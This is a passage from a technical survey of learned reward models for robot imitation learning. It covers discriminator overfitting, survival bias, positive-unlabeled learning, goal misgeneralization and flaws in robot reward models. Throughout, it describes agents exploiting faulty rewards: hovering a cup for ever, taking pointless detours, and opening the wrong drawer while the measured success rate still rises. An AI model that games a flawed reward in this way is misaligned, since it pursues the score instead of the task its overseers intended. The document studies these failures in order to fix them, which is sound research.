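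Suppose the owner records 50 demonstrations, and half of the discriminator's training examples come from these and half from the policy. If the discriminator only checks whether the cup ends up on the plate, it classifies 95% of the examples correctly when the policy succeeds 10% of the time, but only 55% when the policy succeeds 90% of the time. If a spoon lay in a slightly different place in each demonstration, the discriminator could memorise the 50 positions and classify every example correctly, however often the policy succeeds. Using the spoon's position therefore improves its accuracy more as the robot gets better at the task. Once the discriminator relies on that position, a perfect placement with the spoon anywhere else gets almost no reward.

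In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) used 100 human demonstrations to train a simulated arm to lift a red block. When they added two irrelevant blocks to the scene, the discriminator memorised the initial block positions in all 100 demonstrations. It scored those demonstrations close to 1 but scored 25 new ones below 0.5, as if they came from the policy. In a control experiment, every practice attempt started with the blocks in positions copied from a demonstration, so the discriminator could no longer use the positions to tell demonstrations from attempts. The policy did much better, which is strong evidence that the memorising had hurt it.

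Restricting the discriminator's input won't solve this, because it needs the blocks' positions to detect whether the arm has lifted one. Żołna and colleagues' method, TRAIL, instead uses the first ten frames of each episode. Little has happened by then, so demonstrations and practice attempts should differ only in irrelevant ways. If the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, the algorithm reverses the discriminator's loss on them, which trains it to stop relying on those differences.

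On the task with extra blocks, TRAIL reached a reward of about 180 out of 200, compared with about 30 for GAIL. Both methods ended practice attempts early when the attempts seemed to be going well, so that fewer successes became negative examples. Both needed random changes to the images, such as cropping and altered brightness. Without these, TRAIL scored about 10. On the task without extra blocks, TRAIL did slightly worse than GAIL, at about 155 to 165.

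Irrelevant differences can also exist before training starts. To teach a legged robot from recordings of people, developers first map the human movements onto the robot's body, which can make the feet slide or pass through the floor. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PDM*, explain that a discriminator can use these errors to separate the recordings from anything the robot does. They therefore train a second policy to follow the recordings in simulation and use its movements as the positive examples. The simulated robot can perform all of these movements, and the discriminator no longer separated them from the learning robot's movements early in training.

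A discriminator may learn the right feature and still be useless as a reward. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) describes one trained on a game with a peg and a ball. With everything else held fixed, its score fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball, as it should, but only very slightly. This may be because the expert moved at up to 0.2 metres per second and the policy at up to 1.0, so the discriminator could have told them apart by speed alone.

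### Successes labelled as failures

Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured how much damage comes from using the policy's successes as negative examples. Their agent follows written instructions, such as "go to the yellow key", in a grid world. They used the true outcomes to remove successful attempts from the discriminator's negatives, but hid those outcomes from the agent. With about 2,000 demonstrations, this raised GAIL's success rate from 52.3% to 99.5%. With 125,000, the rate rose only from 98.7% to 99.7%, so the mislabelled successes matter most when demonstrations are scarce.

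This is only a diagnosis, because it requires knowing which attempts succeeded. For practical use, Żołna and colleagues show the discriminator each of the agent's attempts paired with a wrong instruction. An attempt that reached the yellow key has almost certainly failed to reach the red ball, so it is a reliable negative example for the red ball instruction, whether or not it succeeded at its original one. They also train a second discriminator to tell finished demonstrations from unfinished ones. With 2,000 demonstrations, the two changes together raised the success rate to 98.9%.

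One variant of GAIL made its negatives from the demonstrations alone, by swapping their instructions. This prevented the agent's successes from being counted as failures, but the discriminator also never saw the agent's mistakes, and the agent seems to have exploited this. When the task was to put one object next to another, the agent succeeded 53.1% of the time with the largest set of demonstrations, compared with 94.9% for ordinary GAIL. Adding a discriminator for unfinished demonstrations raised the variant's success rate to 99.6%.

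*Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the same dilemma for rewards like the one in Random Expert Distillation. It criticises learning these rewards entirely offline from positive examples, but notes that methods using the agent's behaviour as negative examples need careful regularisation.

### Rewards for staying and rewards for quitting

Even a perfect discriminator can encourage the wrong behaviour if finishing the task ends the episode. The agent usually receives no reward after that, so whether it gains by finishing depends on whether the reward at each step is positive or negative. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) call this problem reward bias in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*.

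GAIL's reward of −log(1 − D) is never negative. If D is 1/2 everywhere, the robot earns 0.69 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its total discounted reward is 0.69 / (1 − 0.99), or about 69, if it never finishes. If it puts the cup on the plate after 20 steps, which ends the episode, the total is only about 12.6. The robot therefore does best by holding the cup above the plate for ever, a problem called survival bias.

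Another common reward, log D, is never positive, so it can favour ending the episode early, a problem called termination bias. When D is 1/2, each step's reward is −0.69, and a 20-step placement totals −12.6 with a discount factor of 0.99. If knocking the cup off the table also ends the episode, the robot can do that in one step and get a total of only −0.69.

A discriminator that distinguishes good actions from bad ones doesn't necessarily help. An example with the same structure as one from Kostrikov and colleagues shows why. Suppose a demonstration has two steps: carry the cup to the plate, then set it down. The policy carries the cup to the plate, carries it back, carries it to the plate again and sets it down. The best possible discriminator then gives these rewards:

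- **Carrying the cup to the plate** makes up half of both behaviours, so D is 1/2 and the reward is 0.69.
- **Setting it down** makes up half of the demonstration and a quarter of the policy's behaviour, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10.
- **Carrying it back** never appears in the demonstration, so D and the reward are both 0.

With discounting, the demonstrated behaviour earns 1.78 and the version with the pointless detour earns 2.44.

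A bias of this kind can also make a useless reward look good. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed a discriminator's output at 0.5 and used it to train a simulated one-legged robot. Each episode ends when the robot falls over, so a constant positive reward encourages it to stay upright. Without any demonstrations, the robot scored about a third as much as the expert, more than a policy that copied the expert's actions.

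A temporary peak in success rate is poor evidence that a learned reward works. *TAD* (2026) trained a robot policy with random noise as the reward, and its success rate during practice still peaked at 42%. In another run, several changes made the discriminator worse at telling the expert from the policy, but the success rate in a separate test stayed near the baseline, at 26.2%.

To remove the bias, Kostrikov and colleagues have the discriminator also score what happens after an episode ends. They add an absorbing state, an imaginary state that follows the last step and repeats forever, to both the demonstrations and the policy's episodes. If D is 1/2 there too, the robot keeps earning 0.69 per step after putting the cup down, so finishing is also worth 69. They used 600 human demonstrations to test this on a simulated arm that had to reach a block or push it next to another. GAIL's positive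 reward failed completely without absorbing states, while their method learned quickly.

The absorbing state is the same however the episode ended. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, show that this causes trouble when an episode can also end in failure. They propose the reward

log D − log(1 − D)

which VICE also uses. They call it neutral because it can be positive or negative, and it is zero when D is 1/2. The table gives success rates in five grid worlds. In the first two, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In the others, it can also end with the wrong door or in lava.

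| Reward | Reach goal | Unlock door, reach goal | Open the red one of four doors | Open red door, then blue | Reach goal, avoid lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant −0.69 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| With absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The constant negative reward contains no information about the task, but in the first world it got the agent to the goal every time, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop losing reward. With absorbing states, the agent opened the right one of the four doors about as often as it would have by chance.

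The neutral reward did best or tied for best in every world, but Jena and colleagues' argument for it assumes an ideal discriminator, which rewards expert actions and penalises all others equally. Early in training, a real discriminator can easily tell an untrained policy from the expert. If D is 0.01 for everything the policy does, the neutral reward is −4.6 at every step, so the policy again has an incentive to end the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained with this reward often do so. A discriminator that has memorised the demonstrations could cause the same problem at any stage of training.

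### Treating the policy's behaviour as unlabeled

Xu and Denil argue that overfitting in GAIL has a more basic cause than the choice of network or regularisation. The aim is usually to complete the task, so the discriminator should separate successes from failures. The demonstrations are successes, but the policy's attempts are an unlabelled mixture of both. Treating them all as negatives is a mistake that gets worse as the policy improves.

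Their method, positive-unlabeled reward learning, trains the discriminator with the non-negative estimator from Kiryo and colleagues. It minimises

ηR⁺(demonstrations) + max{−β, R⁻(policy) − ηR⁻(demonstrations)}

R⁺ is the average loss when "success" counts as the correct answer, and R⁻ is the average loss when "failure" does. The class prior η is the share of successes in the policy's behaviour. β, which was usually 0, limits how far below zero the estimated loss on failures may fall.

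Apart from that limit, the best discriminator for this objective is D = ηp_E / p_π. If the policy's successes look like the demonstrations and η is correct, p_π equals ηp_E for a success, so D is 1 for a success, however often the policy succeeds, and 0 for a failure. GAIL's best discriminator gives a success 1/(1 + η), which falls from 0.91 when 10% of the policy's behaviour is successful to 0.53 when 90% is.

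Xu and Denil tested this on the same three tasks, with 50 expert demonstrations each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. They compared plain GAIL, GAIL with randomly altered images, and the PU method with and without the non-negative limit. All four methods came close to the expert at walking. On the lifting task, plain GAIL overfitted from the beginning and never learned, while the full PU method came close to the expert and learned much faster than GAIL with altered images. On the stacking task, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. The full PU method did not match the expert there, but it did much better than GAIL.

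The discriminators' scores support the explanation. During the lifting task, GAIL's discriminator kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer new ones. The PU discriminator accepted all the demonstrations in both groups. Both discriminators rejected nearly all of a separate set of failed attempts.

The same method can also suppress reward delusions. Xu and Denil keep the reward model r that they fitted to recordings, but use it only where a discriminator considers it reliable:

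reward = r(s) if D(s) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

The positive examples here are the recorded states, where the reward model's accuracy is easy to check. The policy's states are unlabeled because only some of them resemble the recordings.

The baselines for the full method were the reward model alone, the lowest score from several models, a discriminator that treated all the policy's states as negatives, and a PU discriminator without the non-negative limit. With the full method, the arm lifted the banana about as well as one trained on the true reward, and it also learned to stack the cubes. When the discriminator treated all the policy's states as negatives, performance on both arm tasks levelled off and then fell. The full method gave the walker no reward once it had stopped moving, and cut the lifting arm's reward as soon as the gripper left the camera's view.

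### A deliberate difference between the scenes

Xu and Denil then gave the discriminators an easy shortcut. In the lifting task, the recordings and demonstrations showed 5 cm cubes beside the banana, while the scene where the policy practised had blocks measuring 4 by 4 by 8 cm. The discriminators could therefore identify the source of every image from the shape of the blocks. Both PU methods did better than their ordinary counterparts, and the one that filtered a reward model stayed close to its best performance.

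The objective helps explain this. Suppose η is 0.5 and the discriminator accepts every scene with cubes and rejects every scene with the longer blocks. If each wrong answer has a loss of 1 and each right answer a loss of 0, R⁻ is 0 for the policy and 1 for the demonstrations. R⁻ for the policy minus η times R⁻ for the demonstrations is then 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, which is below the limit of 0. The algorithm therefore adjusts the discriminator until it accepts about half of the policy's states.

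But the objective doesn't determine which half. The network is likely to select successful lifts because they have the most in common with the demonstrations, but it could also select the half with better lighting. Xu and Denil acknowledge that the selection depends on the kinds of pattern the network tends to learn. The test covers one small difference in one simulated task, so it doesn't show that networks will usually select the right half.

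### A class prior that keeps changing

The method's main weakness is its sensitivity to η. Xu and Denil tried several fixed values for each task and settled on 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking in the imitation tests. In the lifting task, the discriminator classified nearly everything as a failure when η was too low and nearly everything as a success when it was too high. At 0.5, it classified both new demonstrations and failed attempts correctly, and the policy did best. Someone with neither labelled failures nor a true reward would struggle to tune η this way.

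Xu and Denil also admit that a fixed η is not strictly correct, because the share of successes rises as the policy improves. If η stays at 0.5 when only 10% of the policy's behaviour is successful, the objective still pushes the discriminator to accept about half of it, so at least four-fifths of what it accepts are failures. When 90% is successful, the best score for a success is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, barely higher than GAIL's 0.53. A fixed η can therefore make the discriminator accept too many failures early in training and score successes too low later. The discriminator learns from a store of past attempts, so the share of successes it sees changes more slowly than the policy does.

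In the 2020 version of their paper, Xu and Denil report that the PU method does not completely eliminate overfitting. In imitation learning, its performance on both arm tasks tends to level off and eventually decline. They suspect the constantly changing data cause this, and leave adjusting η during training to future work.

### Learning from recorded attempts

The share of successes stops changing if the robot learns only from existing recordings. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, introduced a method for this called ORIL:

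1. Train a reward model on demonstrations and unlabeled recordings, using a PU objective.
2. Use it to score every recorded state.
3. Train a policy to copy a recorded action only if its estimated long-term value is higher than that of the policy's own choice.

ORIL's reward model scores only recorded states, so during training the policy cannot seek out new states that the model wrongly rates highly. But the model could memorise the demonstrations and give everything else a score of 0. ORIL therefore trains the reward model on only half of the unlabeled recordings, and uses all of them to train the policy.

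Żołna and colleagues tested how much harm complete memorisation would do by giving every demonstrated state a reward of 1 and every other state 0. SQIL does well with such rewards when the agent can practise, but here the policy scored only 58 on a block-sliding task, compared with 181 for copying the demonstrations alone, 214 for ORIL and 312 for a policy trained on the true reward. On a banana-stacking task, the scores were 208 with the memorised reward, 257 with ORIL and 300 with the true reward. Replacing the PU objective with TRAIL's penalty gave a slightly higher score for sliding (224) but a much lower one for stacking (178).

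They set η to 0.5 for every task, although they estimated that only about a quarter of the attempts in the arm recordings succeeded. The method can evidently tolerate an error of that size. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) also applies the non-negative estimator to recorded data.

Żołna and colleagues tested this tolerance further by doubling the size of four datasets with attempts by weak policies. On a walking task, ORIL's score hardly changed, from 829 to 836, while the score of a policy that copied all the recordings fell from 396 to 248. But ORIL's score fell by 27% on a task where a simulated humanoid had to run. One possible reason is that the extra failures lowered the true share of successes while η stayed at 0.5, which would make the reward model more likely to count failures as successes.

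## What happens when conditions differ from those of the examples?

The owner took all 50 photographs in one kitchen on one afternoon, but the robot may work for years. Four things can change in that time, and unlabeled images show only some of these changes.

| What changes | Example | What unlabeled images can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The policy reaches new states | The arm learns to hold the cup over the plate | That the states are new, if they look new |
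| The surroundings change | The owner buys a different lamp | That the images are different |
| The share of successes changes | The robot's success rate rises from 30% to 50% | The new share, if successes and failures still look as they did |
| The kind of success changes | The owner starts to accept bowls, or wants every handle to point right | At most that something new has appeared |

The share of successes is hard to track because a rise in the classifier's acceptance rate can have more than one cause. The classifier that accepts 90% of successes and 19% of failures will accept 40% of all attempts when 30% succeed. If it later accepts 54%, the success rate may have risen to 50%. But the robot may also still succeed 30% of the time and now fail in ways that look more like success, so that the classifier accepts 39% of failures.

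What counts as success may change without any change in the images, such as when the owner decides that handles must point right.

PU learning can help to detect a change in the images, such as one caused by a new lamp, but this doesn't show whether the reward still works after the change. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, treat the original images as positives and a mixture of original and changed images as unlabeled. Using features from a pretrained network, their method marks the unlabeled images closest to the originals as unchanged and the furthest as changed, then continues with the images in between. On slight changes to a large photograph collection, with half of the unlabeled images changed, its AUROC was 97.9%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier PU method they tested. When only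 5% were changed, its average AUROC over slight and large changes fell from 98.2% to 91.6%.

### A lamp in every photograph

Suppose the same lamp is on in all 50 photographs. The rules "cup on plate", "lamp on" and "cup on plate with the lamp on" all fit the photographs equally well, and more photographs under the same lamp won't show which one is right.

A labelled failure with the lamp on rules out "lamp on" as the rule for success. But failures can't rule out "cup on plate with the lamp on", because that rule already rejects every failure. Only a success with the lamp off can rule it out. The size principle and conservative boundaries both favour this narrower rule.

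An agent can make a similar mistake even when its reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. The agent had failed many times during training, but it had never reached the end without getting the coin.

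The part of the agent that estimates future reward was also insensitive to the coin, giving about the same estimates with and without one across 950 images. The estimates were highest just before the end wall, but when Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through that wall, it kept going in all 114 cases. The policy and the estimator had therefore learned different substitutes for the goal. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline that got it only incidentally.

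More varied training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their results by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. For the owner, 2% would be one photograph taken with the lamp off. One may not be enough, because a one-class method with ν = 0.1 can leave up to five photographs outside its boundary. The CoinRun agent also lost reward whenever it ran past a coin, whereas nothing penalises a classifier for rejecting successes that nobody photographed.

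In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) later studied which goal an agent learns when several fit its training. They trained agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, then offered them pairs of other objects in 276 test environments. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, and a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often in 89.7% of unseen pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So there is no general rule about which feature matters more, although Brown and Young could predict much of the behaviour from an agent's training history. Preferences from a first round of training also persisted through a second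 round with a different goal.

The same problem affects language models that use tools. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), factual questions that needed a web search came with a particular piece of formatting during training. When the experimenters added that formatting to a maths problem, the model searched the web instead of running code.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training on the levels where the agent's regret, the difference between the best possible score and its own, is largest. If one level in 1,000 has its coin away from the end, an agent that misses it loses only 0.01 points per level on average, so ordinary training may never correct the mistake. But the agent's worst-case regret is the full 10 points. Methods based on regret were more robust in simple grid worlds, though they did not always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.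 But these methods need the true reward. If the robot's learned reward depends on the lamp, its estimates of regret will be wrong too.

### Accurate on test data and wrong in use

Labelled failures don't remove the ambiguity if they share the same accidental feature. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained rewards on about 52,000 pairs of simulated robot runs, each with a label for the better run, so the training data included plenty of bad behaviour. The table shows how often the learned reward scored the better run higher in new pairs, and how often policies succeeded when trained on the learned reward and on the true one.

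| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly every run approached the patient's mouth from the front. Moving the spoon further in that direction almost always brought it closer to the mouth, and the reward came to depend on the direction of movement rather than the distance to the mouth. The policy then learned to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The test pairs could not expose this error because they came from the same kind of runs.

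Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, a case of causal confusion, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies the outcome without causing it. Removing irrelevant measurements from the input helped greatly in the reaching task, but doing so requires knowing which ones are irrelevant.

Failed attempts can even suggest the wrong cause of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that pulls books from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lies on top. In its demonstrations, each movement usually appeared with a particular background colour. A method that compared failed states with successful ones identified the book on top as the cause, but the real cause was the background. Another method traced the failures to particular demonstrations, and rebalancing the data on that basis raised the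 success rate to 84%.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) added short written reasons, such as "avoids collisions", to people's preferences. When conditions differed from those in training, this made the learned reward up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives. For the owner, writing "because the cup is on the plate" may be easier than photographing every combination of lamp, cup and table.

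### Corrections and what they assume

A change in the share of successes is the easiest to correct, provided that successes and failures each look the same as before. Nakajima and Sugiyama (2021), in *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift*, show that the learner only has to move its threshold. If the share changes from η to η′, the classifier should accept an example when its original success probability exceeds

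η(1 − η′) / [η(1 − η′) + (1 − η)η′]

instead of 0.5. If the success rate falls from 30% to 5%, the threshold rises to 0.89. If it rises to 90%, the threshold falls to 0.045. Their method can train the classifier without knowing either share, but setting the threshold still requires both.

Importance weighting deals with covariate shift, in which some inputs become more common and others rarer while the correct label for each input stays the same. It weights each training example by

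w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Suppose 80% of the old images show daylight and 20% show evening, but the robot now works mostly in the evening and the proportions are reversed. Each daylight image gets a weight of 0.25 and each evening image a weight of 4. If ten of the 50 photographs show evening, those ten now count as 40, and the estimate is about as noisy as one from 15 equally weighted photographs. If none shows evening, reweighting can't make up for the missing examples.

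Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, allow the successes to change completely but assume that the failures stay the same. Their method needs unlabeled data from before and after the change, and the share of successes in each set. One version works as follows:

1. Use the old positives and old unlabeled data to estimate how likely each old unlabeled example is to be a failure.
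2. Weight the old unlabeled examples by these probabilities, so that together they stand in for a set of labelled failures.
3. Subtract the failures' expected contribution from the new unlabeled data, and treat the remainder as the new successes.

Suppose half of all failures show a cup beside a plate, and 60% of the new snapshots are failures. Then 30% of the new snapshots should show a cup beside a plate. If many of the other new snapshots show bowls on plates, which never appeared among the old failures, those snapshots must be successes.

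Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this on handwritten digits, with odd digits as positives and even digits as negatives. The table gives error rates for the best of their three methods, for an earlier PU method that uses importance weighting, and for the non-negative estimator from Kiryo and colleagues.

| Labelled positives | Positives in use | Hammoudeh and Lowd | Importance weighting | Non-negative estimator |
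|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd digits | All odd digits | 10.0% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| 7 and 9 | All odd digits | 7.1% | 26.8% | 35.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 5 and 7 | 3.1% | 17.1% | 30.9% |

The last test used only 0 and 2 as negatives. Their methods did worse than the others when nothing had changed, but much better when the positives had changed. They also trained the methods on emails from 2005 and tested them on emails from 2007, when both spam and ordinary email had changed. Their best method misclassified 25.1% of emails, compared with 34.6% for importance weighting and only 0.6% for a classifier trained on labelled emails from 2007.

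Learning is much easier if only the failures change, because the learner can combine its old successes with new unlabeled data. If both successes and failures change arbitrarily, learning is impossible without more information. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) presents a method that allows both to change but needs a small amount of suitable data from the new conditions, which in positive-unlabeled learning could include a few new successes.

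Learning can require an enormous amount of data even when the labelling rule stays the same. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* considers a case where some labelled successes come from situations that never arise in the new conditions. The learner may have to discard these successes, and it can identify them only by checking whether any new unlabeled examples lie nearby. In the worst case, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of measurements per example. With 100 measurements, the bound can reach hundreds of trillions of examples.

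Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, prove a more encouraging result for the case where the successes are representative but the unlabeled data are not. They require the unlabeled data to cover everything that can occur under the true conditions. In the simplest case, this means that for every set of examples S,

P_true(S) ≤ P_unlabeled(S) / σ

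for some known σ between 0 and 1. If half of the owner's snapshots come from the right kitchen and half from a neighbour's, σ is 1/2. The number of examples needed then grows as 1/(εσ)², where ε is the tolerated error.

Treating the unlabelled data as failures and minimising mistakes no longer works. Suppose blue cups on plates appear in 20% of the photographs but, because of the neighbour, in 40% of the snapshots. If the two collections count equally, the classifier makes fewer apparent mistakes by rejecting them. Lee and colleagues instead look for a rule that accepts nearly all the photographs and as few snapshots as possible. One such rule may still be wrong, so they repeat the search on regions where the previous rule might be unreliable, and accept only what all the rules accept.

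### A shift that follows the classifier's errors

These corrections assume that the new conditions stay fixed. But when a policy trains on the classifier's output, each correction changes which states the policy visits next, and the policy drifts towards states whose scores are too high. Tien and colleagues found that irrelevant measurements made the learned reward worse and also made the states the policy reached differ much more from those in the reward's training data.

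Suppose one old snapshot in 10,000 shows a cup hovering over the plate, and the classifier mistakes it for a success. After training, the policy might hold the cup there in 60% of its states. The importance weight for that arrangement is then 6,000, but a collection of 1,000 old snapshots has about a 90% chance of containing no such snapshot. In the result of Lee and colleagues, σ can be at most 1/6,000, which multiplies the required number of examples by at least 36 million compared with σ = 1. The method from Hammoudeh and Lowd has a different problem. Because it assumes that failures never change, it may classify the hovering cup as a new kind of success.

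Collecting fresh unlabeled data as the policy changes avoids much of this. If successes still look the same, only the failures and the share of successes change. This is the easier case, as long as the learner can track that share. But if the robot practises in a different kitchen from the one in the photographs, both its successes and its failures look different. Xu and Denil's test with differently shaped blocks was a mild version of this. A few photographs of successes in the new kitchen would bring back the easier case.

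## What do robot reward models built mostly on successes get wrong, and which failures help?

By 2026, developers were building general-purpose robot reward models meant to work without any photos from the robot's owner. Such a model takes a video of a robot and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and returns a score. Most start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on huge collections of images and text, which developers then adapt using recordings of robots. One of the largest sources of these recordings is Open X-Embodiment, which pools about a million demonstrations by 22 kinds of robot. *RoboReward* gave every recording it took from Open X-Embodiment the top score of 5, because every one showed a success. Because their training data contains so few failures, these models tend to give scores that are too high.

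### Rewards that rise while the nuts spill

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models with human judges. They used recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people set tasks for real robots and mark each attempt from 0 to 100. Whenever two attempts at the same task had different marks, they checked whether each model gave the higher-marked attempt more total reward. Random guessing would be right half the time.

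The models were ReWiND, GVL and Dopamine. ReWiND learns from successes and from artificial failures made from them. GVL uses a general vision-language model (here GPT-5) to estimate progress, and Dopamine is a vision-language model adapted to predict progress. They agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or middle 60s for pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for tasks with tools, such as wiping a whiteboard.

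In one video, a robot was told to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The robot hit the bowl, and all three models still gave it high rewards. In another, a robot was pouring nuts onto a plate, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising while some of the nuts fell on the table.

Developers often test a reward model by checking that its score rises steadily during a successful video. The usual measure, value-order correlation, is 1 when the scores follow the order of the frames perfectly. A model can pass by estimating how long the video has been running. In a November 2026 survey by Liang and colleagues, a control that read only the elapsed time scored 1.000, higher than any of the 27 evaluators they tested. Training can encourage this shortcut. In the version of ReWiND that Tian and colleagues trained, the target for frame t of a successful video with T frames is t/T,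 the share of the video that has passed.

People judge these attempts well without information about force or touch, so Tian and colleagues doubt that its absence from video explains the problem. To test whether failures would help, they added examples of failure to GVL's instructions. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding frame-by-frame scores for those videos improved it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain might be smaller for a task that nobody has seen a robot fail.

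### The wrong drawer

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduced a reward model that learns from more than a million recordings, including many failed attempts. It trains partly by comparing two attempts and picking the better one, so nobody has to score a failure frame by frame. With Robometer as the reward, a real robot's success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85%. It reached only 55% with RoboReward, because RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot did something unrelated, such as picking up the wrong object.

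In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar fault in Robometer. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer. They counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed to do this but opened the upper drawer further. Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points.

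| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True signal from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The small rise under the true signal is within the margin of error. All five policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often than before. Their success rate still rose by ten points, so a developer who watched only that number might have been satisfied.

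When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores for opening the middle one. Robometer had been trained on some failures, so this experiment shows the effect of missing a particular kind of failure rather than of having none. Its training even included videos paired with instructions for a different task, but a model can distinguish opening a drawer from stacking cups without identifying which drawer the instruction means.

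Robometer's published training recipe has the same weakness. It ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In one set of drawer attempts, 89% of the wrong-object failures exceeded that threshold, compared with 73% of the successes.

### Which failures grow

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Developers often maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy π₀. If β sets the size of the penalty, the best policy produces each attempt τ with probability

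π_β(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) e^(r(τ)/β)

where r(τ) is the attempt's reward. When the penalty is large, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is higher than the average over all attempts. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

On the drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average reward of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. The remaining failures, in which the robot mostly made little progress, must therefore have averaged about 0.18. If every attempt earned exactly the average for its type and β were 0.5, success would rise from 17% to 30%, wrong-object failures would rise from 14% to 23%, and other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. The real policies ended up at about 27% success and 25% wrong-object failures, as training replaced attempts that made little progress with more decisive attempts at both the right and wrong drawers.

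The low-scoring failures also made Robometer look accurate. A random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time, an AUROC of 0.850. For successes against wrong-object failures alone it was 0.539, barely better than guessing. Wrong-object failures made up only 17% of all failures, and successes beat the other 83% about 91% of the time, so the overall figure is

0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

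Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76.

The rule needs one refinement when a policy is choosing between particular outcomes, because what matters then is which outcome scores higher. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so it could stack the decoy instead of the red cube. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that Robometer would encourage the wrong stack in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

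The drawer result also held on a real arm. Luo and colleagues ran 120 trials of the initial policy and 120 for each reward, using policies trained in simulation. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 10.0% for the policies trained with the true signal and 24.2% for those trained with Robometer. The gap between the two rewards is about 14 points, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so its size is uncertain, but it is in the same direction as in the simulations.

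They also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it started, rendered the images again, and scored the new images with Robometer. An upper drawer opened by mistake now appeared as it was before the attempt, so opening it earned no reward. Success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9. This fix works only in a simulator, where software can reset objects directly. Giving no reward whenever another object moved failed on the drawer task, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers too.

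### Making failures out of successes

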